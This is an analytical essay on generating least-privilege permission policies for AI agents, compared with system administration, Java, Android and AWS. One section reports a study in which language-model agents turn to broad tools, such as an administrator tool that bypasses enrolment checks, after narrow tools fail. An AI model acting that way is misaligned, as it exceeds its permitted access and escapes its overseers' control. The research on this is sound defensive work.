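Even a log of the right kind of work will miss some actions the agent needs. Suppose an agent needs a certain action, such as issuing a refund, in one run out of 100, and that runs are independent. The chance that the action is absent from 200 logged runs is 0.99^200, or about 13%. If there are 20 such actions, each independent of the others, the chance that the log contains all of them is (1 − 0.134)^20, or about 6%. On average, between two and three will be missing, and roughly one later run in 40 will need an action that the policy forbids.

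| Logged runs | Chance of missing a 1-in-100 action | Chance of missing at least one of 20 such actions | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 55% | over 99.9% | 94% |
| 200 | 13% | 94% | 82% |
| 600 | 0.2% | 5% | 55% |

Abaev and colleagues used sixty requests for each application. Half of the wrongly blocked requests had unusually long inputs or took unusually long to process. The other half followed legitimate sequences that the staging runs hadn't included. Abaev and colleagues conclude that the generator needs a broader sample, but accept that no sample will cover every valid input.

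Real gaps can be worse than the table suggests, because rare actions tend to happen at particular times of year. A log that runs from February to October won't show how an agent closes the books in December, no matter how many runs it contains. A standard accuracy score can hide this kind of gap. Sanders and Yue weight each action by how often it is attempted, so a policy that refuses one attempt in 10,000 scores 99.99%, even if the refused attempt is the annual tax filing.

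A longer log includes more rare actions, but it also preserves permissions the agent no longer needs. If a company stops using a supplier's portal in March, a policy built from the previous twelve months will keep the agent's access until the following March. A 30-day log would drop that access by the end of April, but it would also drop permissions for anything the agent does once a quarter. The permissions people need also change when they change jobs, so Sanders and Yue always test a policy on events from the period after the one used to build it, because mixing the events at random would hide such changes.

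More data narrows one part of AgentGuardian's policies, the patterns for tool inputs. With only ten samples, these patterns accepted practically any text, and with 60 they became much tighter. But extra runs can only add tools and sequences to its graph.

Another response to gaps is to stop forbidding every unfamiliar action. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira et al., 2026) trains a classifier on past runs, both legitimate and attacked, to label each new action as allowed, blocked or ambiguous, based largely on where its arguments came from. For ambiguous actions, the system checks whether sensitive values, such as account numbers, appeared in earlier legitimate runs or come from a trusted source. If that check is inconclusive, a language model compares the action with the user's request. On a dataset that included 3,299 legitimate runs, the system allowed 96.4% of them and blocked 96.8% of attacks,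 and the language model had to decide only 3.1% of actions.

This lets an agent pay a supplier that isn't in any log. But it relies on a model that reads untrusted text to judge the hardest cases. Progent and AgentGuardian avoid this when they check a call. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that the model won't reliably catch a fake invoice that differs from a real one only in its account number.

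### What a log includes that the work did not need

A log can also contain too much, because it records what the agent did, not what the task required. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents use more powerful tools than they need. They built 544 simulated scenarios, each with a task and six tools. Three tools had narrow privileges and three had broad ones, such as administrator access or the ability to skip an approval step. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that any one of the six could complete the task, so that an agent would never have a good reason to prefer a broad tool.

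The first call to each narrow tool returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but a second call would succeed. The broad tools worked on the first call. Yang and colleagues counted a case as over-privileged if the agent used a broad tool within five turns while it still had narrow ones left to try.

Six of the eleven models chose a broad tool in more than 30% of scenarios. The small open models Qwen3-8B and LLaMA-3.1-8B had the highest rates, at 64.9% and 55.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Tool failures caused many of these choices. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool first in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after one narrow tool failed and in 35 after two failed. The rates therefore describe agents whose tools keep failing, and an agent with reliable tools should choose broad ones less often.

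In one scenario, a user asks an agent to enrol a student who has met all the requirements for a biology course. The normal enrolment tool is briefly unavailable, so the agent calls an administrator's tool that forces the enrolment through and bypasses every check. A generator that learned from the successful calls in this run would produce a short policy that matched the log exactly but had the permissions backwards. The policy would permit the forced enrolment and forbid the registrar's ordinary registration tool, which would have worked but which the agent never tried.

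One such run is enough, and if an agent resorts to the administrator's tool in one run out of 100, a log of 200 runs has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99^200) of including at least one. As in the coverage calculation, a log long enough to capture a rare need will also capture an equally rare mistake, and the two can't be told apart by frequency. AgentGuardian can discard actions that fall below a minimum frequency, but a threshold that removes the forced enrolment will also remove a refund that the agent legitimately issues once in 100 runs. Abaev and colleagues offer manual review as the alternative, which requires a reviewer who knows which actions the work requires.

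An agent that made fewer mistakes and chose narrower tools would leave a better log for generating policies. Abaev and colleagues found that smaller models made more planning errors, which carried over into the policies. General safety training doesn't reliably lead agents to choose narrower tools. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests, its harmfulness score on a separate test fell from 41.9 to 6.7, but its use of over-privileged tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training Qwen3-8B specifically to choose narrow tools reduced its use of over-privileged ones from 64.9% to 27.0%. Instructing agents to prefer narrow tools helped less, particularly after failures.

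A team could also remove the broad tools before it starts logging, so that the agent can't misuse them. But it would first have to work out which tools the job doesn't need, and the purpose of logging was to find that out.

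## The case that maintenance, ownership and breakage were the real obstacles

A generator makes the first version of a policy easy to produce, whether it works from the task or the log. Sceptics reply that the harder part was always keeping the policy correct as staff, software and suppliers change. The person who benefits from a narrow policy is seldom the one whose work stops when it is wrong. When work does stop, granting broad access gets it moving again within minutes.

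Field evidence supports each part of this argument, but it comes from people who manage servers, shared files and office doors rather than AI agents.

### How administrators fix a refusal

Xu and colleagues (2017), in *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?*, studied cases in which a system refused someone who should have had access. Many administrators changed settings by trial and error until the refusals stopped, and ended up granting more access than the user needed. Shen, Shan and Zhou (2023) report in *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes* that 38.1% of the problems in that study ended with a fix that granted too much. The cases came from online forums and mailing lists, where people tend to bring problems they couldn't solve alone, so the share among all refusals may well be lower.

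Xu and colleagues put much of the blame on software that gives administrators too little information. Shen and colleagues checked five widely used server programs and found that, at default settings, each logs nothing at between 14.1% and 64.7% of the places where it refuses access. Many of the existing messages omit the information an administrator most needs. The database PostgreSQL has twelve kinds of privilege, but a common message reports only that permission was denied for a certain table, without the user's role or the missing privilege.

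They then gave 32 professionals six real problems to fix, with up to 30 minutes for each. Half saw the original messages, and half saw versions that a tool called SecLog had helped expand with details such as the user, the action and the object. In 96 attempts per group, those with the original messages made 27 fixes that granted too much access, while the other group made one. In one problem, a database user lacked only the REFERENCES privilege, which lets one table point to another. Eight of the 16 people with the original message granted the user ALL privileges on the table, including the right to delete data. Some of them had tried guessing other privileges first and chose ALL when those guesses failed.

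A broad grant is attractive because it works even if the administrator never learns what was wrong. Testing could catch the excess access, but Xiang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) report in *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* that administrators often either don't test access-control changes or test them by hand, without a systematic method.

### Policies that were right when somebody wrote them

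Kazdagli, Tiwari and Kumar (2022) write in *Using Constraint Programming and Graph Representation Learning for Generating Interpretable Cloud Security Policies* that even well-designed cloud policies can deteriorate because developers add services, employees change teams, and administrators rarely remove unused permissions. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. They used 6 to 12 months of activity records to compute better policies for eight companies, not to track how the existing policies changed over time.

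The design by Kazdagli and colleagues is better evidence of how much maintenance matters, because they chose looser policies than their software could compute so that administrators could maintain them. Their program sorts users into a limited number of groups, and a user can reach a data store only if the old policy and the new group both allow it. Blocking each user from every data store that the user hasn't touched would be the simplest way to remove unused access, but administrators would struggle to keep a separate policy current for every person. Kazdagli and colleagues also leave the old policies unedited, for fear of introducing mistakes, and suggest tolerating a small share of unused permissions, such as 15%, because this makes the groups easier for administrators to understand.

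Failing to remove old permissions can be very expensive. *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management* (Bauer, Cranor and colleagues, 2009) cites the French bank Société Générale, which reported a $7.2 billion trading loss in 2008. An employee who had moved from monitoring trades to making them had kept access rights from his old job. Even if a generator had written a perfect policy for each job, someone at the bank would still have needed to revoke his old access when he moved.

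### Who decides, who makes the change and who gets the blame

Bauer and colleagues interviewed 13 people who managed access at two universities and three non-profit organisations. Most of them looked after doors and keys, and none worked for a commercial company, so the study is better evidence of how access management goes wrong than of how often it does.

In these organisations, the people who decide who should have access (policy makers) are usually not the people who operate the system (implementers). Policy makers typically can't see or change the policy as implemented. Implementers can change it, but they often don't know what it should be, and their largest problem is finding out what needs to change and when. Six of the interviewees described staff changes that nobody had told them about.

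One implementer, whom Bauer and colleagues call Fred, manages a file server. When someone asks for access to a folder, he looks up the owner and requires their consent. Fairly often the owner has left, and Fred has to email an administrative assistant to ask who has taken over. Another implementer, Ralf, said his own memory was his organisation's most complete documentation. Ralf also dislikes exceptions. He would set up a private folder for two colleagues once, but not five times, because keeping track of such arrangements becomes "an administrative nightmare". Three other implementers also tried to ban exceptions. That is a problem for least privilege, because a narrow policy consists largely of arrangements for one person or one job.

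Giving people the right information doesn't guarantee that they act on it. One administrator sent policy makers a monthly list of who had access to what. Two of the recipients, whose organisation took security very seriously, reviewed their lists once or twice a year and occasionally found people who shouldn't have had access.

Most of the implementers interviewed kept emails requesting changes, so that they could prove who was responsible if a change caused trouble. Such an email protects an implementer who widens access on request. But hardly anyone asks for less access, so an implementer who narrows a policy on their own initiative has no such protection if something breaks.

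An administrator's incentives can conflict with the company's, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a payroll job fails because its account lacks a permission. Finding the exact permission would take the administrator three hours, which would cost the company $300. Granting every permission would take five minutes but add a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a breach costing $1 million, an expected loss of $1,000 a year. The company should therefore prefer the three-hour search. But the administrator has to find those hours while the payroll department keeps calling. In nearly every year no breach would occur, and the administrator would bear almost none of the loss if one did.

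### Java's Security Manager

Java had a least-privilege system, the Security Manager, for about 25 years before its developers abandoned it. The Security Manager checked sensitive operations such as opening a file or a network connection. It began as a way to confine applets, small programs that web browsers downloaded and ran. From Java 1.2, it treated all code as untrusted, and a policy file listed what each part of an application could do. In *JEP 411* (2021), OpenJDK, the project that develops Java, announced that it would phase out the Security Manager. *JEP 486* (Mullan and Buckley, 2024) set out how Java 24 would disable it permanently.

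According to OpenJDK, so few developers used Java's Security Manager because it blocked every sensitive operation they hadn't explicitly permitted. Suppose a developer only wants to limit which directory an application can read. She grants permission to read that directory and turns the Security Manager on, but the application then fails when it tries to write a file. She can't allow everything except reading other directories, so she has to find and list every sensitive operation the application performs.

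Libraries make this harder. The Security Manager approves an operation only if all the code that led to it has permission. If an application calls a library that reads a settings file, the application needs permission to read the file too. The library's developer can prevent this with a special command, but most developers have no interest in learning the rules for using it safely. It is easier to grant `AllPermission`, which allows everything. Mullan and Buckley say that only a tiny number of applications ever enabled the Security Manager, and that most of those "blindly grant all permissions to their code".

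| Reason for the low use or the removal | Obstacle it points to |
|---|---|
| Developers must find and list every permission an application needs | Authoring cost, and breakage when they miss one |
| Developers lack tools to infer and check permissions | Authoring cost |
| Application developers must also grant what their libraries need | Authoring cost and ownership, since the knowledge lies with someone else |
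| Developers grant `AllPermission` to get code running | Breakage |
| Checks slow programs down, so the system is off by default | None of the four |
| Over 1,000 methods in Java must check permissions, and over 1,200 must raise their own | Upkeep of the enforcement code, not of anyone's policy |
| Browsers no longer run applets, and the system can't stop most current threats | None of the four, since these reduce the benefit |

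This record supports the sceptics less than it first appears to. Inside Java (2024), a news site run by Oracle's Java team, lists "maintenance overhead" among the reasons for the removal, but the phrase refers to the work of the people who develop Java. They had to review every change to those 2,200 or so methods carefully, whether or not anybody had written a policy. That isn't evidence that Java's users found their policies hard to keep current. Agents could still require similar work from developers, because somebody has to maintain the checks around each tool, and a policy generator doesn't reduce that.

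The effort of writing policies, on the other hand, comes up several times. OpenJDK calls working out the permissions for an application and its libraries "practically insurmountable". Optimists can fairly say that a policy generator solves this problem.

Java did have a policy generator, however. In *Why JEP 411 Will Have a Negative Impact on Java Security*, Firmstone describes a free tool that watches an application run and writes a policy file with the permissions it used. The developer reads the file, removes anything a library shouldn't have, such as a connection to an unfamiliar address, and turns on enforcement. Firmstone also offers a faster replacement for Java's slow policy component. Still, few people used the Security Manager. This is only weak evidence against generators, because the tool came from outside the Java project and many developers may never have heard of it. The tool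 also left developers with files to review, and Firmstone recommends a separate one for each release of Java, because the same task needs different permissions in different releases.

Firmstone's description of how developers give up supports the optimists. Most stop while still working out the permissions, before maintenance or ownership could become obstacles. Only the most determined finish a policy file, and they then turn the system off because it is slow. The studies of administrators cover systems that already had policies, so they leave out the developers who stopped early.

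The search engine Elasticsearch is one of the few applications that OpenJDK names as shipping with its own policy. Its developers wrote both the code and the policy, so they knew what the code needed and could update the two together. Most organisations in the interviews had split that knowledge and control between different people.

### A year's cost for one policy

A simple calculation shows how much the cost of writing matters beside the other costs. In hours of staff time, one policy costs in its first year:

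cost = *a* + *n* × *u* + *k* × *b*

Here *a* is the time to write the policy, *n* is the number of changes a year, and *u* is the time each change takes. The policy wrongly blocks *k* jobs a year, and *b* is the time lost to each one, including finding the cause. The figures below are illustrative, not measured.

| Cost | Calculation | Hours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 4 | 4 | 14% |
| Changes | 12 × 0.5 | 6 | 21% |
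| Blocked jobs | 3 × 6 | 18 | 64% |
| Total | | 28 | |

A generator that eliminated the work of writing the policy would save 14% of the hours spent in the first year. Over three years it would save about 5%, or 4 hours out of 76, because the company writes the policy once but repeats the other work every year.

The optimists are right if policies take long enough to write. If writing one took 24 hours, eliminating that work would halve the hours spent in the first year. A Java developer could plausibly have needed that long to trace every permission used by an application and all its libraries. The sceptics' figures fit a short policy for a job people already understand.

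The total also ignores the order in which the burdens arise. Someone has to write a policy before it brings any benefit, and a developer with a free afternoon may never start a job that takes a day, even if the later burdens would be much larger. Eliminating the effort of writing could therefore lead to many more narrow policies while saving little work on each. Whether those policies stayed narrow would depend on the other two burdens.

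### The optimists' reply

After writing the first version of a policy, a generator can update it when something changes, which reduces *u*, and explain refusals, which reduces *b*.

| What the generator changes | Total hours | Compared with 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing becomes free | 24 | 14% less |
| Writing and changes become free | 18 | 36% less |
| Writing becomes free, and each blocked job costs 2 hours, not 6 | 12 | 57% less |
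| As in the row above, and each change takes 0.1 hours | 7.2 | 74% less |
| Writing and changes become free, but the policy blocks 5 jobs, not 3 | 30 | 7% more |

The reply succeeds mainly if *b* falls. There is good evidence that it can, because the better messages in the experiment by Shen and colleagues cut diagnosis time by 64.2%. If all of *b* fell by that much, it would drop from 6 hours to about 2. But the participants already knew that the user should have access, and they had the power to grant it. In an organisation, *b* also includes the time it takes to notice the failure, find someone who can approve a fix, and redo the job. If diagnosis takes only 2 of the 6 hours, the same improvement reduces *b* to about 4.7 hours, and combining it with eliminating the time spent writing policies saves 28%.

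Software can also suggest fixes. *Multiview* describes a system that tries out configuration changes and reports several that would restore access while granting as little as possible. It also shows how each change would affect the rest of the system. An administrator then has to choose, for example, between adding a temporary worker to the finance group and letting her into a single folder. That choice depends on what the company hired her to do.

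The experiment on log messages weakens the argument from incentives too. The participants had nothing to lose if someone later broke into the test servers, yet they nearly always chose the narrow fix when the message made that fix clear. Interviewed afterwards, people who had granted ALL privileges said they would have granted only the necessary one if they had seen the better message. In the payroll example, a tool that found the missing permission in five minutes would make the narrow fix as quick as the broad one, leaving the administrator no reason to prefer the broad one.

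That works for repairs, when the administrator has to do something anyway, but not for removing old permissions, because doing nothing is always quicker. Recommenders for Android and cloud accounts address the problem of removing old permissions.

How far *u* can fall depends on whether the generator receives data about changes. At one of the universities that Bauer and colleagues studied, the card system used the registrar's records to give students and staff access to shared buildings when they joined and remove it when they left, with no work by an administrator. Automation can remove most of the work of handling a change if another office keeps an accurate record of it. If the information is only in Ralf's memory, someone has to ask him before a generator can rewrite the rule, even though the rewriting takes seconds.

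Some evidence about ownership also supports the optimists. Bauer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of Bauer's in which policy makers given a more flexible access system created less permissive policies that suited their needs better. The researchers recommend letting policy makers edit the policy directly. A generator that accepts plain language could make that possible for people who would never learn a policy language.

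The last figure, *k*, could get worse. An organisation that replaces a broad policy with a narrow one will usually see more blocked jobs, and in the illustration, two extra ones a year cancel all the time saved by eliminating the work of writing and changing policies. Agents could produce far more than two. AgentGuardian, the log-based generator, wrongly blocked 8 of 80 ordinary requests in its tests. At that rate, an agent that handles 1,000 requests a year would have 100 blocked. If each took six hours to sort out, the policy would take up 600 hours a year, and nobody would keep it. If each took five minutes, the total would be about eight hours.

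## What Android developers did with automated permission advice

Since 2011, Android developers have had software that can point out unnecessary permissions. Every Android app has a manifest, a file that lists the permissions the app requests, such as reading contacts or using the camera. The developer writes this list and can remove a permission by deleting a line. If developers kept unnecessary permissions only because they didn't know which ones to remove, this advice should have clearly reduced the number they kept.

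Many developers removed some permissions after Google's app store began warning them about unusual ones. Nobody seems to have counted how many developers used the research tools, so the fact that many apps still request more permissions than they need doesn't show that developers ignored the advice.

### Tools that worked out what an app needs

*Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) introduced Stowaway, a tool that analyzes finished apps using a map of which Android functions require which permissions. Android's documentation gave this information for only 78 functions, so Felt and colleagues modified Android 2.2 to log every permission check, ran automatically generated tests on its functions, and corrected the results by hand. The tests covered 85% of the functions and found 1,259 that check permissions.

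Stowaway finds the functions an app calls, looks up the permissions they require and compares them with those in the app's manifest. When it can't determine whether an app reads or changes certain stored data, it accepts the permissions for both, so it will miss some that the app doesn't need.

Stowaway flagged 323 of 900 apps as requesting unnecessary permissions. Felt and colleagues checked its reports by hand on a separate sample of 40 apps and found that 39 of the 42 permissions it reported as unnecessary were in fact unnecessary, a false-alarm rate of 7%. They did not measure how many unnecessary permissions it missed. False alarms were probably more common among the 105 of the 900 apps that chose some of their functions while running, in ways Stowaway couldn't trace. It flagged 53% of those apps, compared with 33% of the rest.

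Vidas, Christin and Cranor introduced the Permission Check Tool the same year in *Curbing Android Permission Creep*. It was a plug-in for Eclipse, the code editor that Android developers were then advised to use. They built their map by reading the documentation. The plug-in searched the developer's source code for functions on the map and reported an error for any permission that none of them required. Eclipse would not build the app until the developer fixed the problem or cleared the error. A missing permission produced only a warning.

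The documentation was so incomplete that the plug-in could have stopped a developer from building an app whose permissions were all necessary. Vidas and colleagues published no error rate and called their tool "beta quality". They used it to find unnecessary permissions in six open-source apps, including seven in one app.

Later plug-ins included PermitMe, from 2014, and PerHelper. According to *Handling over-privileged Android applications based on the minimum permission set identification*, by Tebib, André and colleagues, both took their maps from PScout, which extracted permission requirements from Android's own code.

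Each new version of Android needs a new map. Vidas and colleagues expected a finished map to need little maintenance, since the functions in a given version don't change, but researchers who have published their paper have little reason to keep making new ones. When Tebib and colleagues looked for the three plug-ins in about 2022, they found none available. *Preventing Permissions Security Issues in Android*, an earlier review by Tebib, Andre and colleagues, had already listed ties to old Android versions among the tools' main weaknesses.

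Tebib and colleagues also tried four general code-checking products on an app with an unused permission planted in it, and none reported it. They tested only one app and were introducing a plug-in of their own, but the result suggests that developers who already used such products wouldn't necessarily have received this advice.

There appear to be no published figures on how many developers used Stowaway, the Permission Check Tool or PermitMe. Other researchers used Stowaway's map, including Stevens, Ganz and colleagues (2013), in *Asking for (and about) Permissions Used by Android Apps*. PermitMe's creators tested it in a user study, but the participants may never have used it at work. The disappearance of a plug-in by 2022 doesn't show how many people used it in 2014. Developers may have made little use of these tools, but the evidence doesn't establish that.

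Google's editor, Android Studio, reached far more developers. *DPerm* (2017) describes a check in Android Studio that warned developers when their code needed a permission missing from the manifest. Developers would have wanted that warning anyway, because missing permissions make apps fail. A review, *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026), still proposes that development tools warn about surplus permissions, because developers under pressure to release new features have little time to investigate each permission.

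### How Google Play chose which developers to warn

In August 2017, Google began warning developers about unusual permissions in their apps. The warning appeared in the Play Console, the website where developers manage their apps on Google Play. It was part of the Pre-Launch Report, which gives the results of automated tests Google runs on an app before release. *Reducing Permission Requests in Mobile Apps* (Peddinti, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2019) describes the system Google built.

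Google's system compared each app with others that did a similar job, rather than trying to work out which permissions the app's code needed. Peddinti and colleagues considered code analysis too unreliable, because test runs don't reach all of an app's code and inspecting the code misses anything the app downloads later.

To find these peers, Google trained a language model on app names, categories and descriptions, translated into English where necessary. It added data on which apps users clicked when Google Play suggested them beside another app. The model represented each app as a list of 200 numbers, and apps with similar lists counted as peers. Gmail's closest peer was another email app, at a distance of 0.41, while a chess app was 0.85 away. Nearly every app had 150 to 200 peers.

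Google employees rated how similar the proposed peers were, and Peddinti and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. In a test on over 400 pairs, the model's choices averaged 0.81, compared with 0.51 for an older method that used only descriptions. A method that used only clicks scored 0.79, but it had no suggestions for about a tenth of the apps because those apps were new or unpopular.

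At first, the system warned a developer if fewer than 1% of an app's peers requested the same permission. In September 2018, Google raised the threshold to 3%. A developer whose app had 200 peers would therefore get a warning if at most one peer requested the permission under the first rule, or at most five under the second.

Suppose a chess app reads the user's calendar to schedule matches, and only one of its 200 peers requests calendar access. Google's system warns the developer even though the app uses the permission. Stowaway would not, because the code calls a function that needs it. Conversely, if ten of the peers include the same unused permission, copied from an online tutorial, Stowaway can flag it in all of them, but Google's system will not flag it in any.

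That second case could be common. The unnecessary permission Stowaway found most often was for checking the state of the network connection. About 5% of the apps whose code it could fully trace requested this permission without needing it, and other apps requested it for good reasons, so it will often be above the 3% limit. Peddinti and colleagues write that their method fails if more than 97% of an app's peers request the same unnecessary permission, but by their own rule it fails once 3% do.

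The warning gave the share of similar apps that used the permission and the number that had stopped requesting it. It also said that users prefer apps with fewer permissions, and that requesting unnecessary ones "can affect your app's visibility on Google Play". It suggested looking for an alternative or explaining to users why the app needed the permission. A developer could ignore the warning, but it reappeared with the next version if the permission was still unusual.

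Peddinti and colleagues explain the remark about visibility as a reminder that an app might lose installs if users think a permission is unnecessary, and they don't report that Google ranked any app lower. But a developer who depended on Google Play for customers could easily have read the remark as a threat.

### What developers removed

Between August 2017 and February 2019, Google warned developers about 28,446 permissions in 19,215 apps. Developers then removed at least one permission from 11,289 of these apps (59%).

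The 59% includes any app that lost any permission, whether or not the warning had mentioned it. Developers removed only 5,725 of the permissions they had been warned about, or 20%. Even if each of these came from a different app, only 30% of the warned apps would have dropped a permission named in a warning. The other 45,866 removals, 89% of the total, involved permissions the warnings hadn't mentioned. For example, Google warned about permission to read shared storage only 29 times, but developers in this group removed it 1,374 times.

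Peddinti and colleagues suggest that the warnings led developers to review their whole list of permissions. This is plausible because removing other permissions didn't make a warning go away. But developers also drop permissions when they change features or replace libraries, the ready-made code that apps include. The researchers therefore compared the warned apps with two other groups.

| Group | Apps | Removed at least one permission | Average permissions removed per app |
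|---|---|---|---|
| Warned | 19,215 | 59% | 2.7 |
| Unusual permissions, but the developer didn't receive the report | About 12,000 | 45% | 1.7 |
| No unusual permissions | Over 1 million | 9% | 0.3 |

The middle row is the better comparison because apps with unusual permissions have more to remove. If the warned apps had behaved like the apps in that row, 45% would have dropped a permission anyway. The warning would then account for the remaining 14 percentage points, or about 2,600 of the 11,289 apps, and for about one extra permission removed per warned app, or some 19,000 in all.

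Even these estimates may be too high, because Google didn't choose at random who received the report. It went to developers who submitted their apps for testing, and they may also have been more careful or released new versions more often, which would have given them more chances to clean up the manifest. The three groups had similar proportions of popular and unpopular apps, but their developers may still have worked differently. The differences between the groups are statistically significant, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but that doesn't show that the warning caused them.

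Some removals also came so long after the warning that the developer may have dropped the permission for an unrelated reason. Of the removals that matched a warning, about 5% came within a day and half within three months. A quarter came in the next version, but 30% took ten versions or more.

The widely quoted figure of 55 billion affected installs is the total installs of every warned app that dropped a permission, assuming all users updated to the latest version. Someone with ten of these apps is counted ten times. The total also includes apps whose developers would have removed a permission without a warning.

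Developers who received a warning also removed 60,993 permissions from their other apps that had received no warning. This could be a large additional benefit, but Peddinti and colleagues had no comparison group for these apps, so it is unknown how many of the removals the warnings caused.

### The warning after 2019

Google's 2020 blog post *Helping Developers with Permission Requests* said the warning was still in use and repeated the figures of nearly 60% and 55 billion. It also said that a warning could disappear without any action by the developer, because Google frequently recalculated each app's peers. Google doesn't appear to have published new results since.

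In *Stuck in the Permissions With You*, outside researchers Tahaei, Abu-Salma and Rashid (2023) credit the warning with improving developers' decisions but describe unused permissions as a continuing problem. The 19 developers they interviewed rarely removed permissions. Some had requested overlapping ones, such as precise and approximate location, because they weren't sure which they needed and didn't want the app to crash.

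*Many a Little Makes a Mickle* (Liao and Xing, 2026) examined 9,875 apps with at least 10 million downloads each and found that 76% showed at least one possible sign of handling more data than necessary. These signs included sending sensitive data over the network as well as requesting sensitive permissions unnecessarily, so the figure doesn't show how common unnecessary permission requests were. It also doesn't show that the warning stopped working, because the warning was never designed to detect unused permissions that many similar apps share.

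Liao and Xing also tested whether language models repeat developers' habits. They gave 30 Android programming tasks involving personal data to three models and the coding tool Cursor. The resulting code contained between 46 and 59 risky practices, a category that includes unnecessary permissions. The number fell to zero when Liao and Xing added their own guidelines to the instructions, so a model that writes code can follow such advice immediately, but someone still has to supply it.

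For some sensitive permissions, Google has gone beyond advice that developers could ignore and set binding rules. In October 2018 it announced limits on which apps could request access to call logs and text messages. Developers whose apps target Android 17 or later must also submit a declaration to keep full access to users' contacts.

### Why the less precise advice may have worked

| | Code-analysis tools | Google Play's warning |
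|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 7% of Stowaway's sampled reports were wrong | No published error rate; developers kept 80% of the flagged permissions |
| Timing | When a developer chose to run the tool | Before release, and again with each new version |
| Who delivered it | Researchers, whose tools developers had to find and install | The store that distributes the apps |
| Incentive | Good practice; the Permission Check Tool also blocked builds | Users' preferences and a hint about visibility |
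| Risk of breakage | A false alarm could lead a developer to remove a permission the app needs | The app might well use the permission, so removing it could cost a feature |

Google's warnings were less precise than Stowaway's reports and often left the developer more work. When Stowaway correctly reports an unused permission, the developer can delete a line and the app will run as before. But after a warning from Google about calendar access, the developer of the chess app would have to drop the scheduling feature or find another way to provide it. That may explain why developers removed only 7% of the camera permissions they were warned about. Peddinti and colleagues don't report how many removals broke something.

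Google's warning is the only one of these systems with published evidence that developers acted on it at scale, even though it didn't generate a policy or determine what any app needed. This suggests that delivery and incentives mattered. Google could show the warning on a website developers already used, repeat it with every version, and connect it to something they cared about.

The inference is limited because nobody has shown developers Stowaway's findings through the Play Console, or shown them Google's warning without the sentence about visibility. Peddinti and colleagues recommend experiments with different versions of the warning, which could separate the effect of the comparison with competitors from the effect of the incentive.

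Felt and colleagues found evidence for both lack of knowledge and poor incentives. Most of the over-privileged apps whose code Stowaway could fully trace had only one unnecessary permission, often because of a misunderstanding. Of the apps that requested camera access without needing it, 81% took pictures by opening the phone's own camera app, which already had the permission. Better information could fix such mistakes. But Android at the time didn't automatically install updates that requested new permissions, so developers also had a reason to ask for more than they needed from the start. Even a perfectly accurate list of unused permissions wouldn't have removed that incentive.

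Android also avoids most of the ownership problems that administrators described, because the developer who receives the advice usually knows what the app does and can change its code and manifest without anyone's approval. The main exception is libraries, which can bring in permissions of their own. *DPerm* quotes a developer who had not added the surplus permission in his app's manifest. Android's build software had put it there because the app used certain libraries.

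## What cloud customers did with automated permission advice

Cloud accounts have the ownership problem that Android mostly avoids. In a large company, a security team often receives the advice to narrow a permission, while the developers who know what the program does work on another team. The advice is better informed than any Android developers got, because a cloud provider can record which permissions an account uses instead of inferring them from code or similar apps.

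Amazon and Google have offered automated permission advice for years, and Microsoft sold a version until 2025. None appears to have published the share of recommendations that customers apply, so there is no cloud figure to compare with the 59% from Google Play. Any claim that customers make little use of the advice rests on indirect evidence, such as how much work the tools leave to the customer.

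### From an Amazon log to a working policy

The main tool from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, is IAM Access Analyzer. Since 2021 it has been able to write a policy from CloudTrail, the log of activity in an AWS account. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation*, an administrator chooses a role and a period of up to 90 days, and Access Analyzer drafts a policy listing the actions the role used in that period. The administrator completes the draft, attaches it to the role, and can then remove the old, broader policies.

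An AWS role can generally do whatever any of its policies allows, so attaching the new policy doesn't narrow the role's permissions unless the administrator also removes the old one.

Completing the draft can take detailed knowledge of the program. Suppose a program reads invoices from an S3 storage bucket and then starts a processing job that runs under a second role. Access Analyzer detects that the program used S3 but doesn't identify the reads, because it leaves out data events, the log entries for work on individual files. The administrator has to pick the right S3 actions from a menu and replace a placeholder with the bucket's name. The program also needs the `iam:PassRole` permission to give the second role to the job. CloudTrail doesn't track the use of this permission, so the draft omits it, and the job will fail unless the administrator adds it.

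The missing permission, `iam:PassRole`, is dangerous to add by guesswork. In their talk *Reducing Risk of Credential Compromise @Netflix*, Bengtson and McPeak describe it as a common way for people to gain privileges they shouldn't have.

A draft policy may also include permissions the program doesn't need. Access Analyzer reviews every logged event, including requests that AWS refused, so an action the program attempted by mistake could end up in the policy.

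Access Analyzer can now list individual actions for many more services than it could at first. For the rest, it can report only that the role used the service. Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy, counted 16 services with action-level detail in April 2021, 58 that August and 142 in October 2022. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation now extends coverage* (2023) put the number at over 200. AWS had 258 services in mid-2021, according to Security Boulevard's *Least Privilege, Automated and Gift Wrapped for You* (2021), and about 350 in 2023, according to Moolrajani's *Identifying & Reducing Permission Explosion in AWS* (2023). If these counts are comparable, action-level coverage was about 6% of services in April 2021, low enough to give an administrator good reason to abandon the tool, and nearly 60% in 2023.

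### Advice about unused permissions

Policy generation starts when somebody requests it, but in November 2023 AWS added a feature that regularly checks a whole organisation for unused roles, passwords, access keys and permissions (AWS, 2023). The feature covers unused permissions in every service, but according to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings*, it can identify individual unused actions only for listed services. In June 2024, AWS added recommendations that include a narrower replacement for each policy.

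AWS's *Refine unused access using IAM Access Analyzer recommendations* gives the example of a role with three policies. The role never used the first, which gives read access to Amazon's language-model service, so Access Analyzer recommends detaching it. The second uses wildcards to allow all read and list actions in S3, and the recommended replacement lists about twenty actions individually. The third allows four Lambda actions, and its replacement keeps the two that the role used.

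The recommended S3 policy still lets the role read files from every bucket in the account, because AWS keeps the resources and conditions from the old policy. AWS says this lets customers make changes in stages, and it also makes a replacement less likely to break something. But the recommendations, like the PrivLess counts, cover only actions, not the resources those actions reach.

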